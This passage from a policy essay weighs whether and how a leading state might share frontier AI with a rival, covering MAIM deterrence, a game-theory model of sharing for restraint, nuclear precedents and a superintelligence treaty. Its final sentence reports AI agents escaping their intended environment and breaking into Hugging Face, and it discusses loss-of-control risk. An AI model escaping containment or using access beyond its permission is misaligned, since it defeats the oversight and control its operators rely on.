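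Their deterrence proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals should expect them to sabotage its project. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think big AI projects are so easy to disrupt that this standoff is already the default. They want to make the standoff safer, for example by having states build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

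Threats like these work on governments, which have data centres and much else to lose. They may not work on terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and AI could supply the expertise a similar group lacks.

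Hendrycks and colleagues don't think defenders who have the same AI could keep up with attackers. A cure for an engineered disease takes time to develop while the disease spreads by itself, and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades. On this point they disagree with people who want to spread AI widely so that everyone can defend themselves.

They propose three controls. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, using sales licences and chips that report their approximate location. Developers would guard their weights and research ideas more closely. Companies that offer AI to the public would check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous biology, and filter out harmful requests from everyone else.

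The plan is much less strict about rival great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that American companies could keep their secrets from the most capable states, partly because Chinese nationals, whose expertise the companies need, make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of them. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists. They want several "responsible states" to have weaponizable models, and reject both a monopoly and release to everyone. They think publishing the models may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

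*Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore a strong argument against publishing dangerous models, but a weaker one against a controlled transfer to China. It does suggest such a transfer may be unnecessary, because if each side can already stop the other from pulling far ahead, neither needs a copy of the other's best model to feel safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues also supply much of the standard reply, which is that large states have their own reasons to be careful. No government gains if terrorists obtain its most dangerous technology. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States acted out of self-interest when it started the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped to contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hatz reports a related argument from another work she reviews, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to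 each other and both wanted to stop further spread. If China had its own copy of the best American model, it might become keener to keep that model from everyone else.

The reply works better for deliberate misuse and onward spread than for accidents, because a government that guards its weapons well can still accept a high risk of losing control of its AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10% if the alternative were falling behind.

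Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence is hard to combine with secrecy, because security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival states to see what a project is doing and sabotage it. Rivals would also have to notice and act before the project gave its owner a decisive advantage. Sharing weights could make it harder for them to act in time. Barnett expects that a model able to do AI research by itself could drive rapid progress without another huge training run, and saboteurs would find that work harder to locate if it were spread over many small sites.

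### Openness and the race

Nick Bostrom made many of these points early, when leading laboratories still published much of their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he asks what would happen if developers released their code and scientific ideas as they went along. He separates the problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the problem of getting its owners to use it for the common good.

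His main concern is that openness would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. A leader that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system can take that time only if it is at least six months ahead. If its lead is shorter, waiting lets a less careful developer go first. Similarly, if making an AI safe slows it to a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, its developer can use it only if nobody is close behind. With many competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

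Sharing with one state takes away the leader's time to pause as fully as publication would, if that state is the nearest competitor. Washington could order all American companies to slow down together, but it could not give that order to China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds in its model that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are almost level. The danger that one of many holders will be reckless comes mainly from publication.

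Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Even if they did, they might not protect human interests, and close copies might all have the same fault.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will seize control of the future, and outsiders may notice dangers that a laboratory has convinced itself aren't there. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, which is close to Goldstein and Salib's case for sharing. Bostrom tentatively judges that the loss of time for safety matters more, at least for someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk of extinction and similar disasters. But he thinks developers should share safety techniques, as long as they don't reveal too much else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*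 is more wary, because joint safety work can also improve a rival's capabilities.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers are open in the early years, when others would soon learn the same things anyway, and become secretive when AI gets dangerous. This would avoid much of the harm. But a developer that can stop sharing at the critical moment cannot credibly promise to keep sharing, so its openness would reassure a rival no more than hosted access does.

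## Sharing in exchange for restraint

The leading state might accept the dangers of sharing AI if its rival gave up something dangerous in return. People who hold this view think sharing AI unconditionally is a mistake, because it makes the rival more capable without limiting the rival's own risky work. They would share only in exchange for such limits, and would stop if the rival broke the deal.

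*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to examine when two rivals would keep such a deal with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them for signs that they are building weapons.

### A race with shared accidents

In the model, two states collect knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and one of them starts ahead. The same steps repeat in every period:

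1. Each state decides whether to do research. A period of research costs 1, and the model measures all other gains and losses against that cost.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, which harms both states.
3. A new discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic position of both states. The state that gets there first gains in every later period, the other loses in every later period, and the race ends. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
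4. If one state is ahead, it may give the other some, all or none of its extra knowledge.

Ordinary discoveries also benefit the states that have them, and a state benefits most when it is the only one. If a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a sole owner, two states that both have it get 0.45 each. A failure harms both states equally, whichever one caused it. Each state therefore ignores part of the harm its research does, and the two may race even when both would be better off if one of them stopped.

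Under the pact, the leader passes on one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so both states advance a step and the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. The leader has already tested what it passes on, so the laggard doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. The leader never shares transformative AI itself.

The laggard's knowledge grows as fast, on average, as if it were doing its own research, and it pays nothing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Because one state experiments instead of two, there are also half as many failures. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts doing research, cooperation ends for good and both states do what they would have done without a pact, which is usually to race.

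### Why the gap matters

One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows how narrow the conditions can be. A state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Failures in one state's research cause each side an expected loss of 0.25 per period. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a sole owner, winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it is worth −4. The discount factor is 0.95, so a state values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now.

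Suppose the leader has just made a discovery and is tempted to withhold the older one it owes. Doing so would earn it 0.9 instead of 0.45 from the older discovery in every later period. A gain of 1 in every later period is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …, or 19, today, so the extra 0.45 is worth about 8.6. The leader has to weigh this gain against the race that would follow, which would bring more failures and some chance that the laggard wins.

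The laggard has to compare the pact, under which it is certain to come second, with a race that it might win. With these numbers, it would win about 35% of races that it started one discovery behind and 24% of those that it started two behind. Solving the model for each gap gives the following values:

| Gap | Leader's gain from withholding | Leader's loss from the race that follows | Value of the pact to the laggard | Value of a race to the laggard | Who breaks the pact? |
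|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 11.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | The laggard |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Neither |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.1 | −2.4 | −8.2 | The leader |

At any gap above 3, the leader has even less to fear from a race, so it also breaks the pact. The laggard has to be close enough for the leader to find sharing worthwhile, but far enough behind to accept second place. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

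The pact works only when the stakes are high. If the harm from losing were only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would break it at every gap because it would have little fear of a race. Raising the stakes can also change the gap at which the pact works. If the harm from losing were 6, the pact would fail at a gap of 2 and work only at 3, because the more a laggard fears losing, the worse its chances in a race must be before it accepts second place.

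If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind may stop doing research even if the leader shares nothing, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. The leader may also go on sharing, however far ahead it is, to avoid the harm from the laggard's failures. The Hopeless Laggard effect probably doesn't describe AI very well, since ordinary advances in AI are already so valuable that a state with no hope of winning would still want to make them. If they are valuable enough, no pact holds in the model, however wide or narrow the gap.

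The model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so China's average lag of seven months doesn't show whether a pact would hold. But the lag limits what the United States could offer. Know-how more than about seven months old would often be of little use to China, because its developers would already have something similar.

### Why not pay in cash?

Paying the laggard in money seems safer than sharing knowledge, because money alone can't be made into a weapon. But the leader keeps doing research while it pays, so the gap grows. Eventually the laggard may be too far behind to race, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning extends back to the start, so neither side would accept the deal. A single large payment also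 fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap stays the same, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. The leader keeps its promise because the laggard remains a serious competitor, which requires the leader to keep sharing. This makes the pact uncomfortable for anyone worried about extra holders of dangerous AI.

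Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash payments work. Payments can last if discoveries are rare, because the gap then grows so slowly that the laggard expects to be paid for a long time. Sharing knowledge works better than paying when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. In late 2026, discoveries are coming quickly, but it is much harder to argue that transformative AI is far away.

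Hosted access is closer to cash than to shared knowledge, because the laggard can use the leader's AI without learning how it works. As with cash, the leader would be tempted to stop providing it once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete. Distillation would weaken this temptation a little by helping the laggard keep up.

### Cheating in secret

Stafford and Trager also consider a version of their model in which the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's discoveries. The laggard can't make much use of what it finds without revealing that it has cheated, and a failure would also expose it. In some cases it still gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to the pact. In others it does better by keeping to the pact, for example when transformative AI is likely to take a long time or failures are very harmful.

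In another version, the laggard cannot tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has just found something new. This can also work, but the arrangement may end if the leader finds nothing for so long that the gap closes. The leader then has nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell whether it was unlucky or is cheating.

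These results show that a pact can survive without perfect monitoring, but in each version only one side is unable to monitor the other. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating, which they think would probably be visible because it takes many staff and a lot of equipment. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A secret project would therefore need fewer people, though it would still need chips.

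### Safe knowledge and a willing loser

The model's most important assumption about catastrophic risk is that shared knowledge is harmless. In the model, failures come only from research, never from what the laggard does with the knowledge it receives. This is reasonable for a method of preventing accidents, but not for AI model weights that the recipient could use to design a weapon or that a thief could steal.

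In the worked example, the pact would fail at any gap if the laggard's use of shared knowledge caused 30% as much harm per period as its own research would have. Even at a gap of 2, the leader would do better to break the pact. The 30% figure applies only to this example, but it shows how much the pact depends on choosing carefully what to share.

The pact also does little to reassure a laggard that fears domination, because it makes the leader's victory certain. In the example, the laggard expects to lose overall even with the pact and accepts only because a race would be worse. Goldstein and Salib want their joint laboratory to remove the fear of domination, whereas under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader just shares enough for the laggard to tolerate it.

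In the model, a frightened laggard can only race or stay out. It can't attack the leader or sabotage its data centres, so the model can't show whether a pact would make war less likely. States also can't choose how much to spend on safety, which is closer to the choice that *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies.

Additional states would further complicate the exchange. The leader shares AI with the laggard partly to make sure of reaching transformative AI first, but the laggard's restraint can't guarantee that if a third state is also racing. The laggard might also sell or leak what it receives, creating a new competitor for both. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a pact that suits its members may be bad for everyone else, and that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

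### The nuclear bargain

The idea of sharing technology in exchange for restraint comes from nuclear history. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology help others use it peacefully. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, other members promised to share civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

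The offer of technology was a later addition. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to any new country. Many of the countries that would have to forgo these weapons objected. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers gave way, and the final text obliged members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible.

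Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. Some countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, and most were far enough from one to accept them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. About 40 countries now have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. No country has managed to produce them while under the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

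Some historians doubt that the offer of technology produced this restraint. Dane Swango argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the major suppliers began to help only countries that had joined nonproliferation agreements. Many countries also had the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons, which may have mattered more to them than reactors.

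A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that the treaty did not require either superpower to accept second place to the other. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, came closer to doing so. Countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work over to an international body when only the United States had the bomb. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It tested its own bomb in 1949. China's position in AI today is more like the Soviet Union's in 1946 than Argentina's in 1968.

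### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear help may have undermined the restraint it was meant to secure if it made weapons easier to build. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk.

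*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) is about a much more dangerous kind of help, which Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance. This means helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of bomb-grade material, or helping it build plants that could produce such material. He counts 12 countries that received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received it.

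Kroenig compared countries year by year, allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system. Sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%. When he matched recipients with similar countries that had received no help, the increase was more than 1,200%.

The size of these effects is uncertain because only three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan, received help and then built a bomb. Kroenig's findings did not change when any one of them was dropped. However, suppliers did not choose recipients at random. A government that badly wanted a bomb was more likely to look for help, and might have succeeded without it. Kroenig partly dealt with this by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, among which assistance still raised the risk by 338%, but some of those governments were more determined than others.

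Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. An energy programme gives a country skills and materials useful for weapons, but it also makes secret weapons work easier to detect, because foreign spies can follow the country's purchases and watch its reactors. A country that depends on nuclear energy also has more to lose from sanctions.

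Miller doesn't directly contradict Kroenig, because a power station is very different from a bomb design. His findings are harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. However, Fuhrmann counts agreements to cooperate, while Miller counts programmes to generate electricity, and a country can have one without the other.

For AI, the important difference is how much the recipient still depends on the supplier. Model weights resemble sensitive nuclear assistance, because they let the recipient skip the hardest part of the work and need no further supplies. Hosted access and rented chips are more like reactor fuel, which the recipient has to keep getting from the supplier. The nuclear studies therefore give a leader more reason to offer hosted access or rented chips than weights in exchange for restraint. But Stafford and Trager's model suggests that the leader will be tempted to stop providing anything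 that leaves the laggard dependent.

The evidence on the treaty itself is more encouraging. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies, of which 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant link. It considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the most advanced. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, and used that estimate to compare members with similar non-members. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed the same, about 50% of the non-members and 11% of the members would pursue a bomb within ten years.

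But countries choose whether to join the treaty, and one with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing, so members might have shown restraint anyway. Governments that do want a bomb have good reason to hide it, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart with any statistical method. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably helped, but this doesn't show that the offer of technology was the reason, because the treaty also brought inspections and the threat of sanctions.

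*The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) more directly supports offering benefits in exchange for restraint. It compares the policies governments used to stop other countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Offers of lasting cooperation were most likely to succeed, while some of the best-known forms of pressure were most likely to backfire. This fits Stafford and Trager's argument that a continuing flow of benefits works better than a one-time benefit.

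Some countries have nevertheless used the bargain as cover. Miller cites Iran, which relied on the treaty's right to peaceful technology to justify acquiring the means to make bomb material. In June 2025, Israel and the United States used military force against Iran's nuclear programme, as a task force report from Harvard's Belfer Center notes. The United States could not enforce an AI agreement with China in that way without risking nuclear war. It would have to rely mainly on threatening to stop sharing. In Stafford and Trager's model, that is the only punishment apart from the race that follows.

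### Trading AI benefits for safety commitments

Several recent proposals apply the nuclear bargain to AI. The best known is *Chips for Peace*, which Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024 and modelled on Atoms for Peace. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict non-members' access to essential inputs such as advanced chips. Countries would therefore have reason to join both to gain the benefits and to avoid the restrictions.

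Exchanging AI access for restraint could appeal to a country with no realistic hope of building frontier AI. Cheap access to good models, help with power grids or a share of the profits might be worth far more to it than a weak national AI programme. China differs because it already makes competitive models and is developing its own chips. Restrictions would hurt it, but they would also give it a reason to become independent.

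Another plan in Hatz's review, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+", comes closer to what a rival would want. It would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set rules for how they may use it, and share benefits with the rest. A rival allowed to have advanced AI would get the technology itself instead of a promise of benefits. But the leader would still need a way to trust another state that has it.

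Sharing benefits is different from sharing power, though the line between them is blurred. Medicines, money and hosted access to older models make a country better off without greatly changing what it could do in a war. Model weights, training know-how and a vote on how to use the strongest systems can change the balance of power. Benefits may be enough to secure a small promise, such as reporting accidents. A promise to stop frontier research would probably require the United States to share some power, because China would be giving up its main protection against American dominance.

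The United States could therefore ask for less restraint than Stafford and Trager's pact requires. It could, for example, share safety methods and some recent know-how if China kept its developers from publishing the weights of models that prove dangerous in an agreed test. China would not have to stop its research or accept second place. Anyone could see if a Chinese developer published such a model, but nobody could then recall the copies, so the agreement would have to deter the first violation. Chinese companies would lose some of the customers that open models attract, and Beijing would want compensation for that too.

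## Reassuring a rival without giving it capability

If the United States gave China safety methods in exchange for a ban on publishing dangerous models, China would gain little new power. Some researchers think similarly mild measures could give the United States much of the reassurance it wants. It could help China make Chinese AI safer, bind itself not to use AI to threaten China's survival, or agree with China that neither country will build the most dangerous systems.

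### Locks on nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for sharing safety knowledge is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Someone who seizes the weapon can't set it off without the code. In the early 1960s, when these locks were new, the United States gave the basic designs to the Soviet Union. Sharing them was in America's interest because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

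The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied transfers of this kind in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, draws on his work to explain why this one succeeded. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

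The United States later decided against sharing the locks with China and Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but the countries' experts had too little history of working together. By then, modern locks also sat deep inside the warhead, and American officials feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal.

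RAND concludes that the United States should start talking to Chinese AI experts now, even if it has nothing to share yet, because it may need those relationships later.

The locks are a good precedent for preventing accidents but a poor one for reassuring a rival. Patell and Guest point out that the locks limit what an individual can do with a weapon but leave the military as a whole free to use it. An American lock gave Moscow no protection against a deliberate American attack. Similarly, shared safety methods could make a Chinese accident less likely but would do little about China's fear of American domination. A leading state that has learned to control its AI reliably may even look more threatening, because it can do more with that AI.

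### Which safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical safety work. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared tools and computers for safety research, and evaluation covers ways of testing what a model can do. The table gives their view of the risks in each.

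| Area | Could it advance AI in general? | Could it help the rival catch up? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a hostile partner do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if both sides check only known facts | Yes, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, by hiding flaws in the checking tools |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
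| Infrastructure | Yes, though perhaps only slightly | Yes, though shared use makes this easier to notice | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, by misusing computers or planting hidden flaws |
| Evaluation | Only indirectly | Yes, through methods that bring out a model's full ability | Yes, in fields such as hacking | Little from shared test questions, more from joint testing |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the others. Their model for verification is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, which limits what the inspecting country can see. To stop a partner from hiding flaws in the checking tools, the two sides could develop those tools in public and pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

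Evaluation is risky because it can reveal ways to make models perform better. To measure the most a model can do, a tester has to find methods that bring out its best performance. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A laggard that learned a new method of this kind from a joint test could use it to improve its own models the same day.

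Among the protocols, a common standard for guarding model weights looks especially useful for limiting onward spread. It could make Chinese models harder to steal without giving China better models. Bucknall and colleagues would limit this work to general standards and methods, because details of how a company protects its weights would help a thief.

RAND is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss topics like risk management and incident reporting instead. The United States might also learn from such discussions, since at the start of 2025 all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme might work.

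### When safer AI is also stronger AI

RAND is cautious because safety work and capability work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the familiar example, can train a model to hold whatever values its owner prefers. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train it to hack. Even research into how models work internally, which developers hope will help them show that a system is safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs helped developers who were short of chips, as many in China are, without making the systems safer.

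Chinese researchers would probably soon discover most of these things themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. That is a good reason to withhold a technique that clearly improves performance, but a weaker reason to withhold one that mainly prevents accidents, because an accident in those few months could also harm Americans.

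Another objection is that even methods that add no capability could increase risk. A government that trusts its AI may use it in more dangerous places, just as a driver with good seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. American officials similarly feared that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to readiness, which could have raised the total risk.

Suppose a safety method halves the yearly chance that a military AI system fails disastrously, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 100 systems in use, the expected number of disasters falls from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But if the method leads generals to deploy 300 systems, the number rises to 0.3.

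Sharing safety research would bring China's military AI into use sooner if commanders are waiting for it to become reliable. If they are going to deploy it anyway for fear of falling behind, the research would make it safer without speeding up deployment. The objection that safety research hastens deployment also applies to America's own armed forces, yet few people would conclude that the Pentagon should do without it.

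### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest address the fear of domination more directly. Under their proposal, the United States would keep its lead in AI but show restraint, meaning it would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

Such a promise could help even if it weren't fully convincing. Suppose Chinese leaders start from the 6% risk in the earlier example. If American promises halved their estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against China, the risk would fall to 3%. That might be low enough to make a preventive attack look like the worse choice. The promise also may not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up.

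The easiest measure is diplomacy. In regular meetings, American officials could explain their aims, point to benefits that China would share, such as cures for diseases, and try to learn whether Beijing is considering an attack. Patell and Guest don't think this would be enough by itself. A government that planned to dominate the world would give the same assurances as one that didn't, and today's officials can't speak for those who will hold office once the United States has overwhelming power. Repeating the assurances over many years would give Beijing some evidence that American aims weren't changing.

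American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States has already promised this respect in the UN Charter and, to China specifically, in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. A model trained to follow this rule would tend to refuse to help plan an attack on a foreign state's independence. Even if the government could bypass the rule, its adoption would give China some evidence of American intentions.

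A rule that no American system could ever break would be far more reassuring, but Patell and Guest describe major obstacles to creating one. Users can still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Retraining could remove the rule, so China would have to check every later version and make sure no secret model existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons. The rule would also have to carry over whenever one AI system helped build the next. If engineers did make a model's values permanent, they could no longer correct mistakes in them.

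AI chips might one day contain devices that stop a model from having certain abilities, but the technology could take several years to develop and would not solve the problem of discoveries with military uses.

### Making a first strike harder to order

Patell and Guest suggest that Congress make it harder for a president to order a first strike, a surprise attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force and only then notified Congress, within 48 hours. Presidents have argued that air strikes such as those on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 did not need congressional approval.

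A new law could require the president to consult Congress beforehand, but it would need careful wording. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a bill that never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. Congress would also need to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president tell only a few senior members about some operations.

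Patell and Guest also suggest smaller measures. The president could appoint commanders with a record of restraint, the Defense Department could adopt a policy against striking first, and Congress could see more of the department's most secret weapons programmes. Governments already do this sort of thing, so these measures are more realistic than unbreakable rules for AI. But they could backfire, because a new rule about AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were nearly ready.

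### Putting something valuable at risk

Escrow would give the United States a material reason to keep its promise. A third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest suggest using computing power. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States set out to crush a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

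Chips suit this purpose better than money because they can stay abroad indefinitely while Americans keep using them. Money is no use to its owner until the third party returns it, and an aggressive government could attack once it has the money back.

The hard part is deciding how many chips to put in escrow. They would deter a government that wanted to dominate the world only if it valued them more than world domination, and no president is likely to put that much at risk. A country with an overwhelming military advantage might also take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else. Escrow could also help create a new holder of frontier AI, because a host that kept the chips would gain much of what it needs to run it.

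Weapons that enforce the promise automatically are even more speculative. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy had attacked. "Automatic degradation" would shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a political version of this automatic penalty. If a member reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

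Both kinds of device would have to identify correctly who had attacked whom, and both sides would have reason to feed them false evidence. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its shields, and an enemy might fake an American attack to shut down American data centres. A weapon that switched off inside another country's borders would be easier to trust, because it would only have to detect its own location.

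Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such devices today, and doubt that it should. They hope that several of the milder measures together could convince China's leaders where one would not. That seems plausible if those leaders are only moderately worried, but if they are very worried, the United States would need the measures that bind it most tightly, which don't yet exist.

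### Agreeing not to build it

Katzke and Futerman favour a verified agreement under which neither the United States nor China would build superintelligence, so China would not have to trust American promises about its use.

Competition between rival states over frontier AI has been described as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did, so an agreement would be much harder to keep.

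In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so even poor inspections would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

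That result depends on how bad it is to be the only state that held back. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, each state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would also hold back. A laggard that fears for its survival is closer to this case, so it would want much better inspections than Katzke and Futerman's numbers imply.

Katzke and Futerman give another example of what inspections could achieve. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5%, holding back would be safer.

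Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a state that shows them too much may help its rival plan an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman agree that the trade-off would probably defeat a treaty covering all AI, but they are more hopeful about one on superintelligence alone. Satellites could spot the data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices on chips could help verify the rest. States could also keep military computers away from the sites where they train the largest models, so that inspectors would learn few military secrets.

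This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies that hope to reach superintelligence are pursuing it by building ever better commercial models, and an inspector might struggle to separate the two projects. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a treaty to need little enforcement. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that governments must be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks a ban. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of starting such a conflict may be enough to enforce the treaty, provided both governments understand that danger. They see a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

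### The companies' proposals for a slower pace

In 2026, people at the leading American companies began to propose limits of their own. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the request. In September he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier work because its agents had escaped from their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face.

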